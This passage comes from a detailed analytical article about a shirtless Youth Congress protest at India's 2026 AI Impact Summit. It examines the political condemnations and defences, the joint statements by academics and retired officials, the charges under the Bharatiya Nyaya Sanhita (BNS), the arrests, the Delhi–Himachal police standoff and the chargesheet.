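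Many of the other parties that condemned the protest govern with the BJP, so the condemnation was less broad than it looked. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, called the protest "disgraceful to the country", and his son Nara Lokesh said he was shocked. Their Telugu Desam Party belongs to the BJP's national coalition. So does the Janata Dal (United), whose spokesperson called the incident "very shameful", according to Asianet Newsable. LatestLY reported that Eknath Shinde, the Shiv Sena leader and deputy chief minister of Maharashtra, spoke of "anti-national conduct". Prem Singh Tamang, the chief minister of Sikkim and another BJP ally, said such disruptions could undermine India's credibility.

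Besides Mayawati's party, two regional parties belonged to neither camp. Rama Rao, of the Bharat Rashtra Samithi, said that agitating on global platforms would show the country in a poor light. Y. S. Jagan Mohan Reddy, a former chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, wrote that the Youth Congress had "made us all feel ashamed". Several of the Youth Congress's allies had made the same criticism, but its reply to Reddy was personal. It brought up the investigations against him and the legacy of his father, who had been a Congress chief minister.

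Criticism from farm groups was perhaps the most awkward for the Youth Congress, because the protesters had claimed to be defending farmers. The Bharatiya Kisan Union, a name that several rival organisations share, and the Bharatiya Krishak Samaj condemned the protest, saying that political differences belonged in institutional forums and not at international events. A parliamentary committee chaired by Nishikant Dubey, a BJP member, also alleged that the protest had harmed India's image.

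### The defence, and doubts inside Congress

Congress leaders began by excusing the protesters more than praising them. On 20 February, the party president, Mallikarjun Kharge, called the protest an expression of anger, according to India Tribune's *From opposition to obstruction* (2026). Gurdeep Singh Sappal, also of Congress, described the protesters as "young men who tend to get over-excited and angered" in Lokmat Times' *‘Over-excited youths’ anger got vented’* (2026). That description fits poorly with the facts, since two of the four arrested men were 35 and 33 years old, and the protesters had planned ahead by wearing printed T-shirts under their jackets to get past security.

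Pawan Khera, the Congress spokesperson, defended the choice of venue on the same day. "Do you hold a protest in a basement?" he asked. He argued that protesters go where the media will notice them, and that the opposition had few other places to be heard because the government's side kept Rahul Gandhi from speaking in parliament and called street protesters anti-national. He added that other things had damaged India's image more, including the Chinese robot dog and the return of Indians from the United States in chains. Jitendra Patwari, who leads Congress in Madhya Pradesh, answered the accusation by calling the trade deal itself "anti-India", according to The Statesman's *‘Congress has become a national shame’*.

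Two Congress ministers in Karnataka responded differently to the protest. Priyank Kharge conceded that its manner might not have been in the "right spirit", but said the BJP should be embarrassed about the Chinese products on display. Eshwara Khandre said there was nothing wrong with the protesters using a fundamental right to oppose policies he considered wrong.

On 21 February the Youth Congress posted a photograph of Mahatma Gandhi labelled "Shirtless Congressi" and said its members were his descendants "even if we are shirtless". Gandhi wore a loincloth for much of his life to identify with India's poor. BJP politicians found the comparison offensive. The post addressed the protesters' shirtlessness but not Yadav's complaint, which was about the foreign delegates.

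Congress became more defiant as the police arrested more people. On 23 February its general secretary K. C. Venugopal called protests "the heart of democracy and not a crime" and demanded that the police release everyone they had detained, according to The Statesman's *Congress slams IYC arrests at AI Summit, calls detentions ‘illegal’ and anti-democracy*. The next day, after the police arrested Chib, Rahul Gandhi wrote that peaceful protest was "our historical legacy" and that he was proud of his "Babbar Sher" (lion) comrades, LatestLY (2026) reported. At a farmers' rally in Bhopal that day, he praised them again and told them not to be afraid, according to Asianet Newsable.

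On 25 February Rahul Gandhi's sister, Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, a Congress general secretary, described non-violent resistance as a heritage from Mahatma Gandhi and millions of other Indians and said the party stood by its "fearless soldiers", according to IANS's *Priyanka Gandhi condemns action against youth wing, reaffirms Cong's 'firm support'*. On 26 February Rahul Gandhi addressed Modi directly: "this is not North Korea, it is India." He said the country was moving towards treating dissent as treason and questions as conspiracy, according to Scroll's *‘This is not North Korea’*.

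These later statements were mostly about whether the state should punish the protesters, which is a separate question from whether they should have chosen the summit. A person could agree with Gandhi on the first and Yadav on the second. Pavan K. Varma, a former diplomat and MP, took roughly this view in *Shirtless Protest Immature, Govt Must Not Overreact*. He thought the protesters could have worn black bands, fasted or asked for a designated area, but he also warned the government against overreacting.

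Two senior Congress figures also expressed doubts about the protest, one of them anonymously. Margaret Alva, a party veteran and the opposition's candidate for vice-president in 2022, said in Bengaluru on 22 February that "dignity should be maintained, discipline should be maintained" at international events. The BJP spokesperson Shehzad Poonawalla used her remark against Congress the next day, writing that the party had "become ally less after topless act", according to The Statesman (2026). The anonymous leader told News Arena that the summit was the wrong forum. The same report said the leadership had decided that the party must defend the Youth Congress anyway.

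### Whether an international event calls for restraint

Vijay Sharma, the BJP deputy chief minister of Chhattisgarh, said he could have understood it if Congress workers had surrounded a minister or an official, but he objected to their doing politics in front of world leaders. Surrounding a minister is at least as disruptive as chanting in an exhibition hall, so the dispute was over whether the presence of foreigners changes what counts as decent protest.

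Modi compared the summit to a wedding, where the host can reasonably ask relatives to put off family quarrels until the guests have gone. Yadav's remark about keeping political battles internal relies on the same idea. But the comparison works less well here because the protesters were objecting to an agreement with the United States, which was never a purely internal matter. It also lets the government decide which events call for restraint, and a government that hosts many summits could often ask its critics to stay silent.

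Congress members of parliament replied that peaceful protests at global summits are routine in democracies. Karan Chourasia, a Youth Congress office-bearer, gave examples in The Wire's *The Jobs Crisis, AI Summit, and the Democratic Right* (2026), including the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, G20 summits in London and Hamburg, and the annual gathering at Davos. These protests were outside the summits, and Chourasia wrote as though the Youth Congress had been outside too, holding placards with unemployment statistics, but its members were inside the venue with T-shirts about Modi, Trump and Epstein. His examples support a right to demonstrate near a summit more strongly than a right to register as an exhibition visitor in order to protest in the hall.

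There is little evidence that the protest did any harm. The politicians who spoke of damage to India's image did not name a foreign government or company that had changed its view of the country. Sharma wrote that foreign visitors were not embarrassed, because such protests are common in Western democracies, and that India's "VIP culture" bothered them more. She cited a critical article in The Economist about the closure of the venue for Modi, which supports her point about the closure but is weak evidence of what delegates thought of the protest. Rajesh Kumar Sethi, a Congress official in Nagaland, argued in Mokokchung Times' *Protests Didn’t Shame India* (2026) that the government's concessions abroad had weakened India's standing, which restates the dispute over the trade deal.

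Both sides also appealed to history. Sappal said in Lokmat Times that Nitin Gadkari, then the BJP president, had climbed a barricade in protest during the 2010 Commonwealth Games in Delhi. He asked whether that had hurt India's reputation too. If the BJP had protested the same way in opposition, its outrage in 2026 would look hypocritical.

Reports from the time do not support this. Business Standard (2010) reported that in August 2010, two months before the Games, Gadkari said that because they were associated with the country's prestige, his party did not oppose them. The BJP had loudly attacked the organisers over delays and corruption, but it softened its criticism once the Games began. Its veteran leader L. K. Advani praised the opening ceremony and said that "as an Indian" he wanted the Games to succeed. Just after they ended, Rediff (2010) cited party sources who said the BJP had decided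 to wait to avoid bad press abroad and protect India's prestige. The party then resumed its campaign.

NDTV's *CWG mess* (2011) shows BJP workers jumping a barricade on their way to parliament in a protest about the Games, but this was in August 2011, ten months after the athletes had left. Police used lathis and tear gas, and the protesters threw things back. Sappal may have confused the dates or had another incident in mind. Either way, the better-documented history favours the BJP, which did hold back during an international event, as it later asked Congress to do.

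The BJP's record does not fully support Himanshu Shukla's claim to The Federal that the party had never chosen to attack the nation's image while Congress was in power. In August 2010, as the Commonwealth Games approached and foreign attention was on the preparations, Gadkari declared that corruption had brought India "international disrepute". He would have answered that the government had caused the disrepute and he was only describing it, which is the same argument Khera and Chib made about Modi in 2026.

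The BJP's historical examples were weaker. R. P. Singh, a party spokesperson, compared the protest to the demonstrations against a citizenship law during Trump's visit to India in February 2020. Singh said that Umar Khalid, an activist accused in that year's Delhi riots, had timed those demonstrations to defame the country. But they had started in December 2019, when parliament passed the law, so Trump's visit cannot explain most of them. Mukhtar Abbas Naqvi, a senior BJP leader, alleged a longer pattern of Congress actions timed to summits and diplomatic visits. Such a pattern would show that the Youth Congress wanted foreigners to notice, as Khera had more or less admitted when he talked about visibility, but not that it was hostile to India.

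The case for restraint is reasonable on grounds of courtesy and tactics. Congress's allies accepted it though they had no wish to help Modi, and the BJP's conduct in 2010 shows that an opposition party can postpone its criticism for a fortnight and lose little. The BJP's use of words like "treason" required a much stronger claim, and neither its examples nor the evidence of harm supports one.

### Youth Congress protests later in 2026

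The Youth Congress continued to plan disruptive protests after the summit. In October 2026, Chib said it would use both conventional and "unconventional" methods, including flash protests and timed demonstrations, to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar (Mathew 2026, *We Will Fight On The Streets, Reclaim Jantar Mantar*). Jantar Mantar is the best-known protest site in Delhi.

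On 20 November Youth Congress members stormed the offices of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in Hyderabad, Gurugram and Mumbai. The next day the organisation gave Meta seven days to restore restricted accounts and disclose which ones it had withheld on government orders over the past six months. It threatened further action "in the courts, on the streets, and at your offices too", according to The New Indian Express' *'Grow a spine'* (2026). Chib had complained in February that the authorities were removing critical posts, and had given this as a reason for protesting at the summit. However, there is no evidence that the Youth Congress modelled the Meta protests on the one in Hall 5.

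## The joint statements by academics and other prominent people

Two groups from outside the parties also condemned the protest. More than 150 academics signed a statement that first appeared on 22 February, and 277 retired judges, officials and military officers published a much angrier one two days later.

### Who organised the academics' statement

News reports differ on how many academics signed the statement and when it came out. On Sunday afternoon the news agency IANS, in Lokmat Times' *'Profoundly regrettable, ill-conceived'* (2026), reported more than 100 signatories. On Monday PTI, in ThePrint's *‘Profoundly regrettable, ill-conceived’* (2026), counted 160 and treated the statement as new that day. Both agencies quoted the same sentences, including the description of the protest as "profoundly regrettable and ill-conceived", so they were reporting one text, which was already public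 on Sunday.

The count probably rose because people were still signing. On Sunday IANS mentioned the vice-chancellors of Kumaun University and Rajasthan Technical University. On Monday PTI named Santishree Dhulipudi Pandit, the vice-chancellor of Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in Delhi, and the directors of three Indian Institutes of Technology: Kamal Kishore Pant of Roorkee, Venkappayya R. Desai of Dharwad and Avinash Kumar Agarwal of Jodhpur. IANS is unlikely to have left these four out if they had already signed.

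The third figure, about 150, comes from a press release by Binay Kumar Singh, director of the Dr Syama Prasad Mookerjee Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank. Babushahi's *Academicians across India condemn Youth Congress' protest at AI Impact Summit* reported on the release, which mentions a "coordinated signature campaign". IANS reported in *Academics, including IIT, IIM chiefs, slam IYC for ‘disgraceful’ conduct* that Singh led the group, and also listed R. D. Kulkarni, vice-chancellor of the University of Mumbai; B. K. Kanaujia, director of the National Institute of Technology in Jalandhar; and N. Ramamoorthy, founding director of the Indian Institute of Management in Amritsar.

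Singh's release was harsher than the statement, calling the protest "disgraceful" and "shameful in the highest order". Those words don't appear in the passages PTI quoted. Singh may have circulated a second text, but he was more likely describing the same one in his own words, since the release came out on the same day as PTI's report, with nearly the same number of signatories and several of the same names. If so, the headlines about disgrace referred to academics who had signed a complaint about poor judgement.

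Senior BJP figures run the Syama Prasad Mookerjee Research Foundation, though it is not formally part of the party. Its *Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) lists the chairman, Anirban Ganguly, as a member of the BJP's national executive and the secretary as a vice-president of the party in Tamil Nadu. B. L. Santhosh, the BJP's national general secretary for organisation, is a trustee. Pandit had spoken at a foundation event in August 2024 about a book on Modi's leadership.

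ThePrint's *How the Right is tackling Left’s intellectual hegemony in Delhi* describes the foundation as one of several think tanks set up after Modi's 2014 victory, which give BJP ministers a platform without being officially affiliated to the party. A senior BJP leader told ThePrint that after the government passed a law against instant divorce among Muslims, Amit Shah, then the party president, wanted an "outside agency" instead of a ministry to hold a public lecture on it, and the foundation was given the job. The BJP had thus used the foundation before to make its case in a less partisan setting, but there is no evidence that the party asked for the 2026 statement.

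Most news readers would not have known any of this. PTI, NDTV and the state broadcaster's brief item, News On AIR's *Academicians from across the country condemn Indian Youth Congress Protest* (2026), did not mention the foundation. IANS and Babushahi named it but left out its links to the BJP. None of these reports included a reply from Congress. In its Sunday report, IANS called the signatories "leading lights" and described the protest as opposition to the AI event itself, although the Youth Congress had denied opposing the event.

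### What the academics argued

The academics wrote that the summit was an international forum where India was presenting its abilities, not a "partisan platform". They said that protesting there showed "a serious lack of judgment" and a failure to distinguish legitimate dissent from the need to protect national prestige. They credited India's progress in AI to its scientists, engineers, companies and universities as well as to policy. This is the most persuasive part of the statement, because someone who had spent months preparing an exhibit could resent the interruption whatever they thought of Modi.

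The academics did not explain how to tell dissent from harm to prestige, at least in the passages the press quoted. Almost any criticism of a government lowers its prestige somewhat if foreigners hear it. One of their two reasons for considering this protest worse than most was that China and Pakistan had tried to belittle the summit, so domestic conduct that seemed to reinforce their message "invites serious scrutiny". But the T-shirts in Hall 5 were about a trade deal and Epstein, not the summit's importance. The objection fits Rahul Gandhi's earlier complaints about Indian data and Chinese products better than it fits the protest.

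They also called the protest "associated with Rahul Gandhi" and reminded him of his responsibilities as a member of parliament. They gave no evidence that Gandhi was involved, and his praise for the protesters came two days after the statement. Singh was more direct on 24 February, when he said that Gandhi should have dealt with such protests inside the party "rather than appearing to support them", according to IANS's *India’s AI push key to achieving developed nation goal by 2047* (2026).

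### Investors and the summit's figures

The academics' other reason was that investors and technology leaders were judging India's credibility as a long-term partner at the time. The worry has some basis, because companies weigh political stability before they build data centres. But a few minutes of chanting by about ten men is weak evidence of instability, and foreign companies in India are used to far larger protests.

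The figures in the statement are also evidence against the claim. The signatories cited $250 billion in investment commitments, 644 AI technologies on display, 326 exhibitors from 37 countries, 41 chief executives of "global technology giants" and nearly 500,000 visitors. They presented the commitments as proof that the world trusted India's technological future, which would mean that the protest had done little to reduce that trust.

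Some of the figures are less impressive than the academics made them sound. Seth Associates' *India AI Summit* (2026) describes the $250 billion as infrastructure-related commitments, with another $20 billion pledged for deep-tech ventures. Pledged money may never be spent, and without a breakdown by country the total is weak evidence of *global* trust, since Indian companies may have made some of the pledges. Before the summit, the government's Press Information Bureau expected more than 40 "global and Indian CEOs", so the figure of 41 is credible, but the executives may not all have come from global giants.

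NDTV's *Serious Lack Of Judgement* also reported a claim that a Stanford University index ranks India third in AI, behind the United States and China, and that India is the first country from the Global South to reach this tier. The second part holds only if China is not counted as part of the Global South, though Beijing says it is. The ranking is from 2025, before the summit, so it cannot show how the summit went or how the protest affected it.

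In the published passages, the academics did not name an investor, company or delegation that changed its plans because of the protest, and no such case has come to light. The exhibition was open again the next day. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, visited that morning and spoke of "huge enthusiasm" among young people, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says Congress act at AI Summit ‘shameful’* (2026). He had every reason to describe the summit as a success, but this was still an odd remark from a government that says the event was badly damaged. ThePrint summarised the foreign coverage as a mix of unmet ambition and "out-of-control" VIP culture, which are complaints about the organisers.

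The protest may still have reduced investment slightly, but any claim that it did is a guess on the available evidence. Companies take years to build what they pledge, and they rarely explain why they invested less than they might have. An investor who hesitated that week would also have had larger concerns, including the US Supreme Court's tariff ruling on the day of the protest.

### The statement of the 277

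The retired judges and officials released their statement, "A National Disgrace at Bharat Mandapam", on 24 February, the day a court sent Chib into police custody. News reports do not identify an organiser.

According to The Statesman's *‘Grotesque betrayal of national dignity’* (2026), the released list had 277 names: 149 armed forces veterans, 102 retired bureaucrats and 26 former judges. PTI's report, carried by NewsDrum (2026), also lists 11 former ambassadors, which would bring the total to 288, but Lokmat Times' *277 signatories including former judges, retired bureaucrats condemn IYC protest* (2026) includes them in the 102 bureaucrats.

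Several signatories had held senior posts. Lokmat Times' *‘National disgrace’* (2026) names B. C. Patel, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, V. S. Kokje, a former acting chief justice in Rajasthan, and Subhro Kamal Mukherjee, a former chief justice in Karnataka. It also names Amitabh Kant, India's former chief negotiator at the G20, and Sanjeev Tripathi, a former head of India's foreign intelligence agency. NDTV's *'Protest Not Anarchy Licence'* adds S. N. Dhingra, a former Delhi High Court judge, and B. L. Vohra, a former police chief of Tripura.

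Their language was close to the BJP's. They called the protest a "grotesque betrayal of national dignity", a "scripted tantrum" and "brainless" politics, and wrote that it had given India's adversaries useful footage. They accepted that democratic protest is a "sacred right" but wanted to keep party disputes out of international forums. This rule is clearer than what the academics offered. It is also much broader than Mayawati's complaint about a "semi-nude" protest, because it would apply whatever the protesters wore.

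The signatories also wrote that true opposition works through "intellectual rigour and parliamentary debate". Khera had already complained that Gandhi could not speak in parliament. In the passages the agencies quoted, the statement's only explicit demand was for a "collective rejection" of any political culture that takes pride in defaming the country.

The most serious accusation was that the protest was "a premeditated act of sabotage", meant to signal instability to investors. The protesters had planned the protest, but the signatories gave no evidence that they meant to frighten investors. None of the reported slogans mentioned investment or AI. Twenty-six of the signatories were former judges, yet they pronounced on the protesters' intentions four days after the event, while the police were still investigating. They were entitled to do so as private citizens, but their former offices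 do not make their opinion a judicial finding.

### What the signatures can show

The signatories were willing to condemn the protest publicly. This is significant for those who run universities or once ran courts, because they had reputations to consider. But the signatures do not show what academics or retired officials in general thought, because the organisers chose whom to approach and the reports do not include how many people refused or never answered. India has roughly 1.6 million college and university teachers, so 160 signatories come to about one for every 10,000 teachers. A survey of 160 randomly chosen teachers would be better evidence of opinion.

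Signing also meant endorsing the whole text, so an academic who only thought the protest rude could not sign without endorsing the passage about China and Pakistan. The central government has a large say in choosing the directors of the Indian Institutes of Technology and the vice-chancellors of central universities such as JNU. This does not make their views insincere, but some of them could have found it awkward to refuse, and readers cannot tell from the lists who felt that way.

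### Other joint letters

Letters like these are a regular part of Indian politics, and Rahul Gandhi is a frequent target. In November 2025, 272 public figures accused him of "venomous rhetoric" against the Election Commission, the body that runs India's elections, according to The Statesman's *‘Venomous rhetoric’*. The signatories were 16 judges, 123 retired civil servants, including 14 former ambassadors, and 133 armed forces veterans. Three months later, the statement on the summit had almost the same total and the same three categories, again with ambassadors among the civil servants. The resemblance suggests that the same network collected the signatures, but proving it would require comparing the two lists name by name or finding an organiser who admitted to both.

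Academics had also written against Gandhi in 2024. In April that year he claimed that all of India's vice-chancellors belonged to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. Times Higher Education reported that vice-chancellors and other representatives of more than 180 universities replied in an open letter on 5 May, in which they defended their selection as merit-based and hoped for legal action against him. JNU was represented, as it was in 2026. Pandit was already its vice-chancellor in August 2024, so she may well have signed both letters, but Times Higher Education did not name individual signatories, and JNU's could have been one of her predecessors. Unlike the 2026 signatories, those in 2024 were also defending their own jobs and reputations.

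In an August 2026 letter, 215 vice-chancellors, former vice-chancellors and other academics criticised Priyanka Gandhi Vadra for calling a member of an exam-reform task force a "gaumutra expert" (an expert in cow urine) in parliament. Most people took the remark to be about V. Kamakoti, the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. NDTV's *215 Academics Slam Priyanka Gandhi's 'Cow Urine' Remark On IIT Professor* identifies neither an organiser nor any signatory, so the letter has no established link to Singh's foundation or the February statement. The signatories asked politicians to criticise a scholar's arguments without dismissive labels, a narrower complaint than the February statement's and one closer to their own work.

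Two more letters appeared in October, during protests against the chief election commissioner, whose resignation the Youth Congress was demanding. In one, 42 people, most of them former judges, called the protests a "calculated campaign", according to The News Minute's *Former judges’ open letter calls SIR protests an attack on constitutional bodies* (2026). In the other, more than 400 academics and students of Indian origin, at universities in 27 countries, criticised what they saw as attempts to undermine confidence in constitutional institutions, according to Outlook India's *‘Spare India From Anarchy’* (2026).

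Critics of the government also issue joint statements. In July 2025, 93 retired officials from the Constitutional Conduct Group, an association of former civil servants, warned that the Election Commission's revision of the voter rolls could disenfranchise much of Bihar, according to The Wire's *Continuing SIR Would Pose Indian Democracy One of Its Biggest Threats Yet*. Unlike the 277, they wrote in the name of a standing group, so readers could look up what else it had published.

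Nobody appears to have organised a comparable statement defending the summit protesters. Academics and retired officials were not necessarily united against them, since some may have disliked both the arrests and the protest and not wanted to sign for either side. The published defences came from individuals, chiefly Manoj Jha and Karan Chourasia, who both belonged to parties in the opposition alliance.

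## The police investigation and the conspiracy allegation

On 24 February, the day the 277 signatories called the protest sabotage, Delhi Police said it resulted from a "deep-rooted conspiracy". Editorji reported that Devesh Chandra Srivastva, the special commissioner who briefed the press, said officers had "substantial evidence" for this. He mentioned CCTV footage from the venue and nearby, and said several other people had helped the protesters, but gave few details.

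The police had begun with a smaller case. On the evening of the protest, police sources listed conspiracy, obstructing a public servant and disobeying an official order, and said they were looking for "stringent sections" to add, according to Lokmat Times' *Youth Congress members booked under non-bailable sections for AI summit protest* (2026). The sources called these offences non-bailable, but obstruction and disobedience are bailable.

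### The charges

By 24 February the police were relying on twelve provisions of the BNS. ThePrint's *‘Symbolic protest, no terrorism hallmarks’* (2026) lists ten, and Srivastva announced two more that day, for rioting and provocation. Newspapers sometimes misdescribed the provisions. ThePrint at first described section 61(2), which punishes conspiracy, as covering assault and disobedience of public servants. Another report attached "grievous hurt" to section 121(1), which covers only ordinary hurt. The requirements and penalties below follow the code as printed in the Bureau of Police Research & Development's *Handbook on the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*.

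| BNS section | What it requires | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 61(2), conspiracy | An agreement to do something illegal, or something legal by illegal means | Same as for the planned offence if that carries two years or more and someone commits it; six months for a lesser one |
| 121(1) | Voluntarily hurting a public servant on duty, or to deter one from duty | Five years |
| 132 | Assault or criminal force against a public servant on duty, or to deter one from duty | Two years |
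| 195(1) | Assaulting or obstructing a public servant who is trying to disperse an unlawful assembly or stop a riot | Three years |
| 221 | Voluntarily obstructing a public servant's work | Three months |
| 223(a) | Knowingly disobeying a lawful order, with actual or likely obstruction, annoyance or injury to someone lawfully employed | Six months |
| 190 | Belonging to an unlawful assembly when a member commits an offence for its common object, or one that members knew to be likely | Same as for that offence |
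| 3(5) | Sharing a common intention with others who carry out a crime | Same as for that crime |
| 196 | Promoting enmity between religious, racial, language or regional groups, castes or communities | Three years |
| 197 | Attacking a group's loyalty or rights because of its identity, or spreading false or misleading information that jeopardises India's sovereignty, unity or security | Three years |
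| 191(1), rioting (added by 24 February) | Force or violence by a member of an unlawful assembly for its common object | Two years, under section 191(2) |
| 192 (added by 24 February) | An illegal act that provokes someone, with the intention or knowledge that it will probably cause a riot | One year if a riot follows, otherwise six months |

A court could impose a fine instead of prison for any of these offences. The longest prison term is five years, as the defence lawyer Rebecca John told a court in late February, according to News Arena India's *Shirtless protest* (2026). Chib's lawyer, Rupesh Singh Bhadoria, had earlier told Pritam, less precisely, that it was under seven years (*‘This is dictatorship’*).

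Several of the charges depend on whether the protesters formed an "unlawful assembly". Under section 189, a group of five or more people is unlawful only if its members share one of a few common objects, such as overawing officials by force, resisting the law or committing an offence. Ten people chanting in a hall do not meet that test merely by being there. But an assembly can become unlawful after it has begun, and if one member then uses violence for the common object, every member is guilty of rioting. To prove rioting, the prosecution would have to show that a protester used force, and the public evidence of that is weak.

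The provocation charge is harder to understand because Srivastva did not explain whom the protesters were accused of provoking. The obvious candidates are the visitors who allegedly pushed and beat them, but that would make the visitors the rioters, and police are not known to have charged any visitor.

Sections 196 and 197 fit the protest worst. Section 196 covers enmity on "any other ground whatsoever", but only between groups of people, and the T-shirts were about a prime minister, a trade deal and a dead financier. The most plausible basis for a charge under section 197 is its clause on false or misleading information, which the BNS added to the older law. Prosecutors would have to prove that "PM is compromised" was false or misleading and that it endangered the country's sovereignty, unity or security. The claim about Modi has little evidence behind it, but a few minutes of chanting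 did not come close to endangering national security.

To prove the disobedience charge, prosecutors must show that there was a specific order and that the protesters knew of it. ThePrint's first report mentioned "prohibitory orders", which in India often restrict gatherings in a particular area, but did not identify one.

### The arrests and the transfer to the Crime Branch

After the four arrests on 20 February, police arrested three Youth Congress members from the Gwalior area of Madhya Pradesh. ThePrint dated all three arrests to 23 February. Police may have arrested one of the three earlier, because IANS (2026) grouped him with the four men from the summit, whose five-day custody was ending on 25 February. IANS wrote that police had arrested him over the "larger conspiracy".

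Police questioned Chib on 23 February and arrested him the next morning, bringing the number of arrests to eight. They called him the "main conspirator" and "mastermind", according to The Hitavada's *IYC chief Chib arrested for AI Summit protest* (2026). Three more arrests in Himachal Pradesh on 25 February made eleven, and News Arena India still gave that figure two days later. The Tribune's *Standoff between Delhi, Shimla police over Youth Congress workers’ arrest* (2026) also gives eleven, but reports that police arrested a former national spokesperson on the same day as Chib, which would make twelve. Eleven is better supported because the police count of eight on 24 February already included Chib.

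The Youth Congress objected to the way police made these arrests. It said that Chib had been cooperating, and his lawyer told the court that he had come in for questioning twice. It also complained that police were serving notices under section 41A of the old criminal procedure code after arresting people. These notices, which the BNSS retains under a different section number, let police summon a suspect instead of making an arrest when the offence carries a prison sentence of no more than seven years. All the charges in this case were in that range, but police can still make an arrest if they have reasons. They told the court that they needed to question Chib alongside the other accused.

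Other complaints are harder to assess. The Youth Congress alleged that police had taken office-bearers' relatives from their homes at midnight and held them for long periods, and that more than 300 police and paramilitary personnel had surrounded its premises. It called this intimidation.

On the day of Chib's arrest, the police moved the case from the local force to the Inter-State Cell of the Crime Branch, the detective wing of Delhi Police. Srivastva cited the number of states involved, the "financial and logistical networks" among the accused and the need for a fuller investigation. The first reason is convincing, since police had already made arrests in Madhya Pradesh and told the court that other accused were in Jammu, Amethi and Himachal Pradesh, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit protest case transferred to Delhi Police Crime Branch* (2026). The claim of a financial network was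 more speculative. The Statesman reported that in court that day the police alleged only that Chib had provided logistics and "maybe funds".

### The standoff in Himachal Pradesh

Congress governs Himachal Pradesh, a hill state north of Delhi, and the state government's relations with Delhi Police were already strained. Around midnight on 21 February, Delhi officers had raided Himachal Sadan, the state's guest house in the capital, amid reports that some protesters had stayed there. The chief minister, Sukhwinder Sukhu, said the raid violated constitutional procedure.

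Early on 25 February, a Delhi police team arrested three Youth Congress members at a resort in Chirgaon, in Shimla district. None of them lived in the state, and police said they had been hiding there since the protest, according to IANS's *AI Summit shirtless case*. The Wire reported that Rahul Vikram, an assistant commissioner on the team, said two of them had protested at the summit and the third was part of the conspiracy. The Wire identifies the officers as members of the Special Cell, Delhi's counter-terrorism unit. The Statesman's *FIR, detention, drama* describes a Crime Branch team, which fits better with the transfer a day earlier.

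The resort's owners complained that 15 to 20 people in plain clothes had taken three guests away by force and removed the CCTV recorder without a receipt. Local police intercepted the vehicles, brought the group to Shimla and asked for documents. The Delhi and Himachal police disagree about what happened next. Delhi officers said the Himachal police confined them for hours, and that the court had no staff to handle their request for transit remand, a magistrate's permission to take an arrested person to another jurisdiction. A Himachal officer said the Delhi team left the court at about 7.30 pm although police had told it to stay.

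Half an hour later, Shimla police stopped the team at Shoghi, on the highway out of the city, and said they had opened a kidnapping case. In a video from the checkpoint, a Delhi officer protests that the team must produce the men in court within 24 hours. A Shimla officer replies that he asked for legal papers that morning and received neither documents nor an FIR number.

The officers took the three men to a magistrate's house at 1.30 am and got the transit remand. Shimla police then stopped the convoy twice more. They wanted a copy of the digital evidence and blocked the vehicle carrying it, but the Delhi team refused to hand over the keys. The standoff ended on the morning of 26 February, when the Delhi team kept the recorder but gave the local police a memo listing what it had seized.

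Delhi Police had the stronger legal position by the end because a magistrate had approved the men's transfer. The local police still had a fair complaint about the recorder, which officers had taken from a private business, and kept investigating the owners' allegations. Party politics probably made both sides less cooperative. Jai Ram Thakur, the leader of the opposition in the state assembly, accused Sukhu of trying to please Rahul Gandhi by sheltering people who had tarnished India's image.

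The footage from the resort is unlikely to add much to the conspiracy case. It could show where three men went after the protest and whom they met, but not what anyone had agreed beforehand.

### The chargesheet

An official said on 29 April that Delhi Police had filed a 5,000-page chargesheet, according to Metro Vaartha's *Month-long planning behind AI Summit protest, site chosen for more eyeballs*. The chargesheet names 18 accused, including Chib and another office-bearer, Manish Sharma, and cites about 130 witnesses. In February, BJP spokesperson Gaurav Bhatia had called Rahul Gandhi the "super mastermind" of the protest. Gandhi is evidently not among the 18, since any newspaper would have led with his name.

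Investigators allege that the accused planned the protest for about a month, meeting at the Youth Congress office and at restaurants in Connaught Place, Safdarjung and other parts of Delhi, where they assigned roles and worked out logistics. One person was responsible for deciding who would take part. According to investigators, the group first considered demonstrating at Jantar Mantar but chose the summit to attract more attention. Somebody then suggested a hall near the exhibition areas that foreign delegates visited. Only a handful of the people they had tried to mobilise turned up.

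A month before the protest was about 20 January, when the US Justice Department had not yet released the Epstein emails and Trump had not announced the trade deal. If the first meetings took place then, the accused cannot have discussed the slogans that later appeared on the T-shirts. They may have begun by planning a different protest, perhaps the one at Jantar Mantar, or the police may be using "month" loosely.

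The T-shirts are the best-documented part of the case. Police said in February that they had found T-shirts and posters in the car of Krishna Hari, one of the four men arrested on the first day. They now say a facility in Okhla, in south-east Delhi, did the printing. The investigation also reached the designer, who received interim protection from a court on 11 March, according to Bar and Bench's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Chib denied knowing where the printing took place, and his lawyer argued that the police could get such information without holding him. Prosecutors answered that the case went beyond the T-shirts to bulk printing and coordination. Even if Chib's denial is true, it does not help him much, because the president of an organisation can approve a protest without knowing who printed the shirts.

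There is less public evidence for the meetings and for the social media group that police sources say the accused used to coordinate. The police wanted custody of the first men they arrested partly to examine their phones, chats and emails, and the allegation may come from those. In February, John argued on behalf of Nigam Bhandari, a Youth Congress general secretary, that there was no incriminating communication and that Bhandari had not been at the venue. The police replied that Bhandari was central to the planning and did not need to be there. A group chat would not necessarily prove John wrong, because messages about T-shirts and meeting times are incriminating only if the protest was a crime.

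Police also told a court that Youth Congress members had scouted Bharat Mandapam in advance. But the exhibition had opened earlier that week, and a registered visitor could have done this by walking around.

Two of the more dramatic claims from February do not appear in Metro Vaartha's account of the chargesheet. The first concerns funding, which police had given as a reason for wanting custody. Printed T-shirts and restaurant meals cost little, so it would be surprising if the protest had needed a financial network. The second, reported in Free Press Journal's *'Shirtless' Protest Row* (2026), is that the group took inspiration from Nepal's Gen Z movement, which brought down the government in September 2025 after days of violence in which dozens of people died. The police may develop both points in the 5,000-page chargesheet, but admiring a movement abroad would not show that the ten men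 intended to repeat its violence.

The case was still pending in late October, when Chib remained on bail, according to webindia123's *AI Summit Protest case* (2026).

### From planning to conspiracy

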